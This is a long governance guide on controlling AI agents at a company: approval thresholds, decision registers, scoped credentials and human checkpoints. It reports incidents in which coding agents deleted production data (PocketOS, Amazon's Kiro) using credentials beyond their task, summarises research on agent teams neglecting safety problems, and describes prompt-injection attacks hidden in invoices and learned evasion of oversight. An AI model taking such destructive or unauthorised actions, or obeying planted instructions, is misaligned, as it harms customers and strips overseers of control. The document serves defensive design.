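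The matrix is most helpful for separating decisions that are risky because nobody knows the right answer from those that are risky because an error would be expensive. A manager can add a lot to an ambiguous decision, but may add little to a large payment that a computer can match with an order and a delivery note. The matrix is less helpful for setting limits, because a €900 payment and a €90,000 payment may be equally unambiguous, and the company still has to decide at what amount the risk becomes high. The matrix also doesn't separately account for how soon an error would show or how often an agent would repeat it.

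### Singapore's risk factors and the cyber agencies' advice

The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework divides risk into impact and likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as how much error is tolerable in the field, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. Likelihood depends on factors such as how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is and how many agents interact. Using a supplier's agent also makes harm more likely, because the company can see and control less of what the agent does.

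The same decision can therefore be riskier in one company than in another. An agent that grants refunds by following a fixed procedure is more predictable than one that reads customers' emails and decides each case at its own discretion. MIT CISR's two dimensions describe the decision itself, so they wouldn't distinguish these agents. However, IMDA gives no weights for its factors, so two careful managers could put the same agent into different classes.

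In a case study in the framework, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorted its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo the error and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

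This is a good model for a small company because it uses only three questions, but the company needs to assign the labels carefully. Dayos put access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, although granting someone access often means changing their permissions. A password reset is also less reversible than it seems if the agent grants it to an impostor, who can copy confidential files before anyone notices.

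The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies likewise recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself, which is close to what happened at the gym.

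### Where the recommendations conflict

The sources disagree most about decisions that have a clear answer but where an error would have serious consequences. MIT CISR would automate many of them within set limits. The cyber agencies would limit AI agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve every high-impact action. IMDA has no such general restriction. It asks organisations to judge whether the risk remaining after all precautions is tolerable, although it counts payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval.

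Suppose an invoice for €900 from a regular supplier matches the order and the delivery note. Under MIT CISR's scheme, the distributor could let the agent pay it. A manager who follows IMDA's list might require approval because it is a payment. The agencies' advice could rule out using the agent at all if the company doesn't consider the payment low-risk, but the agencies don't define where low risk ends.

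The agencies are cautious because they think current methods for testing agents can miss critical security problems. If a company can't tell how often its agent will fail, it is sensible to limit the harm a failure can do. Their advice is also partly meant to guard against attackers, who may look for the most valuable thing an agent can do. The argument for more automation is that people make mistakes too, and that keeping agents away from every payment causes delays and takes up clerks' time. A company would have to compare the agent's errors with its clerks' to know which matter more.

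None of these sources shows that organisations that sort decisions in these ways lose less money or harm fewer people. MIT CISR's interviews covered only nine companies, member organisations fund its research, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. Its results for One NZ cover speed and volume but not error rates. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and on case studies about companies' own systems, including products they sell. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios. The schemes are therefore better as checklists than as proof that a particular decision is safe to automate.

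### When approval pays

A simple calculation can help where the schemes disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *d* the chance that the approver catches the error, and *L* the irreversible loss if the error goes through. Let *c* be the cost of the review, including the delay and any correct actions that the approver blocks.

Without approval, the expected loss is p × L for each action. With approval, some errors still get through, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Approval is therefore worthwhile when

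p × d × L > c.

The following figures are invented and assume that approvers catch half of all errors. Real catch rates vary widely, so a company should measure its own.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's proposals for €60 refunds are wrong and that each review costs €2. A review then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × €60 = €0.30, much less than its cost. If the distributor reviewed all 900 refunds a day, it would spend €1,800 to save €270.

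Suppose that only 0.2% of proposed changes to suppliers' bank details are wrong, but that a wrong one sends two payments of €40,000 to a fraudster before the real supplier complains. A clerk can check a change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, which costs €15. The expected benefit of the check is 0.002 × 0.5 × €80,000 = €80, well above its cost, so requiring approval is worthwhile even though the agent makes fewer mistakes here than with refunds.

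The €900 invoice probably doesn't need approval. If the supplier would credit most mistaken payments, the unrecoverable loss might average €200 per error. At an error rate of 0.5%, approval saves only €0.50 per invoice, less than the €3 cost of the review.

The calculation can also give a limit in euros. For refunds, the break-even loss is €2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = €400, so the distributor could let the agent grant refunds up to €400 and have a clerk approve larger ones. This assumes that large refunds are wrong as often as small ones. If dishonest customers target expensive pumps, the limit should be lower.

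Only some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Approval of new bank details would still be worth its cost if the clerk caught only one error in ten, because the benefit would be €16. If the clerk caught one in twenty, the benefit would be €8, and the company would need to improve the check or drop it.

The error rate is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the agent handles 300 changes of bank details without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, the expected benefit of approval would be €400 per change. Past results are also a poor predictor of fraud, because criminals may send many more false requests once they learn that an agent accepts them.

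This uncertainty is a reason to start with more approval than the calculation seems to require. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, makes this a rule. However capable an AI system is in general, it starts as "unproven" at every type of task it hasn't done before, and moves up only on evidence from work at lower levels of autonomy. Tasks with serious legal, financial or safety consequences never go above the second of four levels. The calculation has no such ceiling, so a very reliable agent could eventually make large payments alone. The ceiling is safer if a company doubts its own estimates, but the company has to keep paying for reviews long after reviewers have stopped finding problems.

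*L* should include what outsiders lose. The gym user lost nothing when a stranger was removed from the waiting list, so if *L* counted only the user's losses, no error rate could have made approval worthwhile. Including the stranger's loss makes *L* greater than zero.

### One faulty rule and a thousand refunds

The calculation treats errors as independent, but AI agents' errors often aren't. Suppose someone updates the refund agent's instructions, and it starts to refund customers whose deliveries arrived on time. Each refund is still only €60, so approving each one still isn't worthwhile. But after 1,000 such refunds, the distributor has lost €60,000.

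The company can apply the test to the change in the instructions, where the error began. If 2% of such changes contain a serious mistake and a reviewer catches half of them, the expected benefit of a review is 0.02 × 0.5 × €60,000 = €600. If a review costs €100, the company should therefore require approval for changes to refund rules and leave individual refunds to the agent. It should also require approval when the AI supplier replaces the model, because the agent may then interpret the old instructions differently.

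The reviewer will miss some faulty changes, so the company also needs limits on totals. Narrow limits work best. Suppose late deliveries normally lead to 40 refunds a day and the faulty rule adds another 100. The company's total rises from 900 refunds to 1,000, which could look like a busy day, and the loss reaches €60,000 after ten days. If the agent may grant only 80 refunds a day for late deliveries, it reaches the limit on the first day, after about 57 wrong refunds and a loss of about €3,400.

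Narrow limits also cause false alarms. A snowstorm might lead to 200 justified claims for late delivery, and the customers would have to wait while someone checks their claims. The distributor can accept a short delay, but it shouldn't set the limit so low that clerks get used to raising it without looking at the claims.

### Decisions that a sum cannot settle

Suppose an agent finds that a customer has probably made false refund claims, and it proposes to close her account and tell her why. The agent is wrong in 1% of such cases, closing an honest customer's account would lose the company €500 in trade, and a proper review costs €20. By the calculation, approval saves only €2.50, far less than the review costs. But many people would object to a company accusing customers of fraud before anyone has looked at the evidence.

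The objection is partly about dignity. Someone who faces an accusation, a dismissal or a disciplinary measure can reasonably expect another person to listen and take responsibility for the judgement. The objection is also about legitimacy. If the distributor has to cut one of its four remaining clerks, the others are more likely to accept the decision from a manager who has the authority to make it and whom they can question.

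The formula can't account for either reason because it includes only the errors an approver catches. If the agent were never wrong, the calculated benefit of having an approver would be zero, but the clerk who lost her job could still complain that no person had considered her case. The company could add an amount for dignity to *L*, but it would probably pick an amount that gave the answer it already wanted. Openly reserving such decisions for people is more honest.

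The list of reserved decisions should be short, however, because each one needs a person with enough time to consider it. People also don't always prefer to deal with a human. A customer who can't pay on time, for example, might find it less embarrassing to arrange instalments with software.

### A sample decision register

The distributor can record the results in a *decision register*, which lists each type of decision in an operation, with its class, limits, approver and owner. The *approver* is the person who decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The sample below covers six types, with invented limits and roles. Its entry on trade credit comes from the legal rules on automated decisions.

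| Decision type | Class | Limits | Approver | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a refund under an existing rule | Agent acts alone | €400 per refund; 80 refunds a day for late deliveries | None within the limits; a clerk above them | Customer service manager |
| Change a refund rule | Person approves | Try the rule on last month's cases first | Finance manager | Customer service manager |
| Pay a regular supplier's invoice that matches order and delivery | Agent acts alone | €1,000 per invoice; €5,000 per supplier per week | None within the limits; finance manager above them, up to €25,000 | Finance director |
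| Change a supplier's bank details | Person approves | No payment to the new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier | Finance manager | Finance director |
| Refuse trade credit to a self-employed customer | Reserved by law, unless an exception applies | Agent may gather facts | Finance manager | Finance director |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | Reserved by the company | Agent may flag the account and collect evidence | Customer service manager | Managing director |

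The weekly limit per supplier prevents invoice splitting and limits the damage if a fraudster gets a false supplier into the records.

The register also needs a rule for actions that nobody thought to list. If the refund agent finds a way to merge two customers' accounts, for example, it shouldn't do so just because no entry forbids it. The safest default is to let an agent do only what the register allows and have a person decide everything else until the owner adds an entry. This will be inconvenient in the first few weeks, when many harmless actions are missing from the list.

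## Assigning authority to approve, to execute and to stop

The distributor's decision register is so far only a document. If the payment agent's bank login works for any amount, only the agent's instructions keep it to the €1,000 limit. Somebody will improvise if a €12,000 invoice falls due while the finance manager is on holiday. The company therefore has to appoint people who know what they may decide, and then set up its systems so the agents can do only what those people have allowed.

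### Owners, approvers and deputies

Each operation needs one owner, because two owners can each assume that the other is watching. At the distributor, the finance director owns supplier payments and the customer service manager owns refunds. Account changes are harder to assign, because delivery addresses concern customer service and suppliers' bank details concern finance. Splitting this operation in two is better than giving it joint owners.

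The owner sets the limits, chooses the approvers, reviews the results and decides whether the agent keeps running. If she leaves most approvals to others, she can judge their decisions more impartially.

Every approver also needs a deputy whose authority has a limit and an end date. The finance director is a better stand-in for the finance manager than the bookkeeper, even though the owner then approves payments for a fortnight. The bookkeeper knows the suppliers, but she compares the bank statement with the ledger every Friday, so she would be checking her own approvals. The finance director should use her own login, because a borrowed password would make her approvals look like the finance manager's.

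The table shows the result for supplier payments, using the invented limits from the distributor's schedule.

| | May approve | May execute | May stop the agent | May restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director (owner) | Up to €250,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finance manager | Up to €25,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Clerks | Up to €1,000, for invoices the agent can't match | Manual payments that someone else approved | Yes | No |
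| Bookkeeper | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payment agent | No | Matching invoices up to €1,000; larger ones after approval | No | No |

### Why a clerk should be able to stop the agent

*Stop authority* is the right to pause or shut down an AI system without asking anyone first. Everyone in the table except the agent has it, because front-line staff often see trouble before their managers do. Suppose a clerk takes her third call from a customer puzzled by a refund at ten o'clock. If she needs permission to stop the refund agent from the customer service manager, who is in a meeting until noon, the agent will grant about 225 more refunds by then, worth €13,500. If she stops it herself and turns out to be wrong, a half-hour pause delays about 56 refunds.

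Factories have long given workers a way to stop production. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't solve the problem in time.

Unlike stopping the agent, restarting it should be the owner's decision, made once she knows what went wrong, because restarting too early repeats the damage. The company should promise not to reprimand anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith. If a manager asks in public who caused a half-hour delay, employees will probably not stop the agent again, even when they need to. If agents work at night, someone on call needs the same right to stop them and a stop mechanism that works, which is a matter of technical design.

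### Teams of agents without a lead

When a group shares responsibility for a result, each member may leave problems to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks. Each team had a manager agent that divided the work and eight agents that wrote code, all nine running on the same model.

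In one task, agents working alone or in teams built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams' software caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only one and five points lower with two weaker models.

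That pattern reversed in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour alone, or from one team task, how safely a team will handle another task.

To find the cause, the researchers had an AI model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they found that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to another agent. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker for the recommender.

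The researchers then tried several remedies. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat in the sepsis task, but not reliably. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system. The most effective remedy was to name one of the eight agents as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager agent write down the safety requirements before the work began. In the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points over the ordinary team, and adding the document brought the gain to 32 points. Only the combination worked reliably, and for one model it closed just part of the gap in the recommender task.

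The safety lead was an AI agent, and all the models were Anthropic's, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human teams. It does suggest that a company with several agents on one job should have one of them check the whole result. The human owner is still necessary, because someone outside the team has to answer for what it does. A lead agent that can change everything in a payment operation, though, would have far more access than is safe. A lead that can only halt the work and alert a person would be less dangerous, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test one.

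### Named managers in British finance

British financial regulation has the best-known system of named owners. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her or ban her from senior posts, but only if it shows that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken.

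TSB, a British bank, is an example of how this works when a supplier does much of the work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built. The platform failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca hadn't built the platform, but the regulator faulted him for not making sure that TSB had enough evidence of the supplier's readiness, which he had the power to do.

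The distributor can use the same kind of written statement, even though it isn't a financial firm. One page for the finance director could list the operations she owns, what she may change without asking, and who stands in for her. Writing these pages also exposes gaps, such as an agent that nobody wants to list as their responsibility.

### Blame without control

Making one person answerable can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,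 and the pilots, who had hardly any practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

The distributor's finance director could end up in a similar position. If the managing director chose the payment agent, the IT department controls its settings, and the finance director learns of a new model from the supplier's newsletter, her name in the register would mainly identify whom to blame.

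If no owner is named, the blame for a failure will probably fall on the clerk who last handled the case, who has even less control. The British regime also judges managers by the steps they could reasonably have taken, so an owner with no power over a failure has a defence. Both arguments for naming an owner depend on her having real powers. The company can check this by asking her to lower the agent's payment limit that same afternoon. If she first needs permission from IT or the managing director, the company should either give her that power or name someone else.

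The objection is still partly valid even then. No owner at the distributor controls how the rented model behaves, and a test of reasonable steps may reward managers who are good at producing paperwork. But the finance director can decide what the agent can access and how much it can spend, and it seems fair to hold her accountable for those decisions.

### Giving each agent its own login

Many agents work under an employee's login or share one technical account with other software. If the payment agent uses the finance manager's login, its payments will be recorded as hers, and it can do everything her login allows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. The company should keep a registry that ties each identity to a role, check it regularly against the agents that are running, and refuse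 access to any agent that isn't in it.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) list what such a registry should contain, including the agent's owner, its tools and the point at which it needs approval. They suggest four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A company can then suspend an agent without deleting its history. They also warn about "shadow agents", which employees set up with their own passwords and never register. Strict procedures can make this worse by encouraging employees to hide their agents, so registering an agent should be easier than hiding it.

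The next principle is *least privilege*, which means giving each identity only the access its work requires. The refund agent needs access to orders and refunds, but not payroll records. Surapani and colleagues would also apply the principle to the details of each action. For instance, an agent that may send emails could be limited to emailing customers with an open complaint.

### Credentials that expire

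A *credential* is a secret, such as a password or access token, that software presents to show that it may do something. A permanent credential for the bank is convenient, but anyone who obtains it can pay anyone at any time. The agencies therefore recommend "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions. The system issues each one when the agent needs it, for one purpose, and it soon expires.

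The agent needs one credential to request another, so Surapani and colleagues separate identity from authority to act, which one password often combines. The agent's permanent identity only establishes which agent is asking. The agent receives authority to act after the system has checked the particular request and, where the register requires it, a person has approved it.

The system should also check authority before every action. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day the agent starts. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Checking each request wouldn't catch everything, but it would block payments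 outside the agent's current limits.

This check has to run outside the AI model. An instruction never to pay more than €1,000 makes a larger payment less likely, but the model may misread it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in an invoice. A check in software close to the agent can take into account which task the agent is working on, but the agent may find a way around it. A check at the bank is much harder to avoid, but the bank may know little beyond whose credential it has received. The distributor could use both, with its own software comparing each payment with the invoice and the bank enforcing a daily maximum.

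An agent that can edit its own permissions can bypass these controls, so the agencies want companies to forbid agents from doing so. The ban has to cover indirect routes too. If the payment agent can write to the file that holds the €1,000 limit, it can in effect set its own limit. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval when an agent gains a tool, even if nobody has changed its instructions. An agent that the finance director approved for reading calendars poses a different risk once it can also send money.

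### Passing authority to another agent

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, and restrictions on the job can get lost when they do. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which an employee asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An outsider has planted a payment request in one of the emails. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent submits the request with a valid credential, so the bank pays. The bank can tell which agent made the request, but not that it came from a stranger's email. Security specialists call the finance agent a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

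The main remedy is to prevent authority from growing as it passes down the chain. If the first agent may only read, every agent it calls for that task may also only read, even if those agents can do more in other tasks. The agencies add that agents should pass on authority only with approval, an expiry time and a record of each handover.

Surapani and colleagues describe these ideas as an intuition shared by a few early sources, and point out that there is no agreed format for turning a request like "summarise my invoices" into limits a bank's computer can check. For now, companies have to write these limits themselves for each kind of task.

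### Paying for the forty pumps

The pump invoice, which billed the distributor €8,400 when it owed €8,000, shows how the steps fit together. The ten-minute limit below is invented.

1. The payment agent signs in under its own identity, which lets it read invoices, orders and warehouse records and propose payments. It can't yet instruct the bank.
2. It proposes paying €8,000 to the account on file and attaches the three documents.
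3. The payment system compares the proposal with the register. The amount is above €1,000, so the finance manager has to approve it, and she does so under her own login.
4. The system issues a credential for one payment of €8,000, to that account and for that invoice, valid for ten minutes.
5. The payment agent hands the credential to a second agent, which runs the connection to the bank. The second agent can't change the amount or the account, or pass the credential on.
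6. Just before the money leaves, the system checks again that both agents are active, that the finance manager's authority covers the amount, that nobody has changed the supplier's bank details since she approved, and that nobody has already used the credential.
7. The bank pays, and the system records which agent proposed and executed the payment and who approved it.

Suppose the invoice contained hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the agent followed them, the proposal in the second step would no longer match the account on file. The system would treat the mismatch as a change of bank details, which requires a phone call to the supplier and a separate approval. If someone tampered with the second agent after the approval, a changed account number would fail the check in the sixth step. These controls don't help if the warehouse record is wrong.

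A company with 150 employees may not be able to build all these controls itself. It can get much of the protection from its bank, since business accounts commonly let a customer require two users for a payment. The company can give its AI agent a login that allows it to prepare larger payments but not release them, so that a person must log in to do so.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database on Friday 24 April 2026. Most of what is known comes from an account its founder, Jer Crane, published the next day and from a reply by Railway, which hosted the database. The two agree on the main events but differ on some details, and some press reports contain errors.

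In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage PocketOS's web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the production volume, which held customers' live data, along with the backups stored there. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

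On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The company had given the agent rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's explanation of its earlier actions isn't reliable evidence of why it took them, although many reports treated this one as a confession. The list does confirm that the rules were in place and didn't prevent the deletion.

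In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API deleted the volume at once. Someone who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added this delay to the API.

The two accounts differ over the backups. Crane believed the agent had destroyed all the recent ones. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at a separate site. The recovery supports Railway on this point. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Crane's first post is still in circulation, although the loss it describes turned out to be temporary.

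Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all and that each one gave full control. Railway replied that it offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that its website didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right, because Railway's limits concern how much of an account a token covers, whereas Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. A token for managing the production web addresses would have needed access to the production project, so even one of Railway's narrower tokens might have let the agent delete the volume.

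Reports of a recovery in half an hour can also mislead, because Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, counted the 30 minutes from when he and Crane were in contact. PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday. Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, but another company makes it.

Railway's claim that its customers can undo every action deserves some caution. In *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION*, an undated exchange on Railway's support forum, another customer had deleted a live project with a typed command, and support staff replied that such deletions were permanent.

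Nobody at PocketOS had given the agent the right to delete anything. It was able to because a file it could read contained a permanent credential for the whole account, and Railway's system didn't require anyone's approval. An expiring token, a token with narrower permissions or a delay would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to repair. Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also argued that written rules for an agent can't be the only layer of safety.

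### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, an AI tool was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that such tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

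Amazon objected publicly, saying that the cause was a user's error in the access settings for a role and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

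A second incident seems to have occurred, but it was probably not an AWS outage. The Financial Times reported two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second one had affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened in another part of Amazon.

The two explanations of the December incident are compatible. The AI tool apparently chose the destructive plan, which Amazon didn't deny in its statement, and the access settings allowed the tool to carry it out. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an engineer may hold excessive permissions for years and never use most of them, whereas an agent working under her login may use any of them to finish a task. Amazon's remedies included mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which reduces the risk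 under either explanation.

Calling the incident a user error also raises Elish's question of who had control. If the engineer didn't know what her permissions allowed, the person who configured the role had more influence on the outcome than she did.

Fortune (2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were live and erased the real site, along with a database of several years' course material. AWS helped him restore the data. Grigorev had made the setup mistake himself, but he also blamed his decision to let the agent both make and execute the changes.

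The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that senior engineers at Amazon's online shop would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon denied having such a requirement, and said that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI and that none had involved AI-written code.

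## Setting the points where work must wait for a person

An *intervention point* is a place in a workflow where the AI must wait for a person to decide. The coding agent at PocketOS did not have to wait for anyone before it deleted the database. The distributor's decision register already lists the approvers, but the company still has to decide what triggers a request, what the approver sees, and what happens if the approver is unavailable.

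People can't approve every step once agents take long chains of actions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore recommends human decisions at defined points in its principle on human oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The organisation chooses these points by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

### What should set off a request

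Singapore's IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint in its framework for AI agents. The first two are that a person should approve high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The third covers unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Fourth, users may add their own boundaries to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for every purchase above a certain amount.

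Software can't check whether something is "high-stakes", so the distributor has to turn these categories into triggers. The table compares five triggers, using invented figures.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Any change to a supplier's bank details | Rare actions with serious effects | Harm from actions that seemed harmless |
| Money limit | A refund above €400 | Large single errors | Many small errors, split payments |
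| Running total | The 81st refund for late delivery in a day | One error that the agent keeps repeating | The first 80 refunds |
| Unusual pattern | A third refund to one address in a week | Some frauds and faults that nobody foresaw | Errors that look normal |
| The agent's uncertainty | Two delivery notes contradict each other | Ambiguous cases | Errors the agent is confident about |

Triggers based on the type of action or the amount are the easiest to enforce, and a clerk knows in advance which cases will reach her. Triggers based on unusual patterns take more work, because someone has to decide what counts as unusual. If the distributor flagged every refund worth more than twice a customer's average, a plumber who normally returns €20 fittings would set off a request the first time he returned a faulty €60 valve. The company should expect to adjust such a trigger for several weeks.

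The agent's own uncertainty takes almost no effort to use as a trigger, but it is the least reliable one. An agent may rightly ask for help when it finds two conflicting delivery notes, but it will find no conflict if it has simply picked up the wrong note, and a good forged invoice looks like any other. Uncertainty should therefore only add requests for help, and a high confidence score should never cancel a request that another trigger requires.

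An intervention point can also come too late in the workflow. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses agents to draft memos on where private banking customers' wealth comes from. According to IMDA, OCBC's staff approve the final memo and also check the work earlier, after the agents have assessed the income documents. A misread tax return is much easier to spot at that stage than in a well-written memo based on it.

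### Why the agent can't decide when to ask

The cyber security agencies say that the people who design or operate a system must decide when it needs approval. This matters in practice because an agent left to decide for itself may not ask, owing to the same mistake that makes its action wrong. If the PocketOS agent mistook the live database for a test copy, as it later wrote, it had no reason to ask anyone. An attacker can also trick an agent into not asking, for example by hiding a false note of the finance manager's approval in an invoice.

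Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its results, may add to the problem. Nannini and colleagues list evasion of oversight among its risks. An agent that scores higher for finishing tasks quickly could learn to choose steps that don't require waiting for a person.

Like the payment limits, the triggers therefore belong in software that the agent can't change. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which the organisation writes an application's limits and human checkpoints into a specification, and software outside the agents enforces them. Execution pauses at each checkpoint until a person gives permission, clarifies something or supplies other input. Where agents pass work to each other across companies, Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for consistent oversight along the chain to whoever runs the coordinating software.

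Employees can also weaken the checkpoints, as a case in IMDA's framework shows. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, reads files without approval but needs it to edit them, run commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command is permanent for that command or project. A user or an organisation can loosen the settings for low-risk projects to reduce the number of prompts. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a permitted command later looks suspicious, for example because it includes an extra instruction to write an unexpected file.

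This is convenient for programmers, but a decision someone makes in a few seconds may apply for months. A user who finds the prompts annoying can also switch some of them off. At the distributor, clerks should be able to add checkpoints to their own work, but only the owner should be able to remove them.

### Single actions, plans, delays and batches

A request for approval can cover one action, a whole plan or a batch of similar cases. The company can also let an action go ahead after a delay unless somebody cancels it.

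Requiring approval for individual actions suits decisions that are rare and serious, such as a change of bank details. The approver needs more choices than yes and no. Bengio and colleagues describe LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets a person approve, edit or reject each action. A clerk who agrees with a refund but not the amount can then correct the amount instead of rejecting the refund and waiting for a new proposal. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the approver accepts or rejects them.

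Approving a plan works for long jobs with predictable steps. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong and another of IMDA's cases, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a buffer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. If base salaries came to €400,000 and the buffer were 5%, the agent could transfer at most €420,000. If the agent swapped two employees' salaries, the ceiling alone wouldn't reveal it, because the total would stay the same. The approval should cover only what is in the plan, so that any extra step needs a new approval.

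With delayed execution, an action goes ahead after a wait unless someone objects, so the delay only helps if somebody has a reason to check. The person affected is often the best one to do it. When a customer's delivery address changes, the distributor can notify her at the email address it already had and wait until the next morning before using the new delivery address. She will recognise a change she didn't ask for, whereas a clerk probably couldn't.

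Batch review suits small, similar cases that can wait a few hours. Suppose 40 refunds just above the €400 limit collect in a list until two o'clock. A clerk who sees them together may notice that four go to the same address, which she could easily miss if they arrived one at a time. But a button that approves all 40 would let her release them without checking any. She should at least have to open the cases that stand out before she can release the others.

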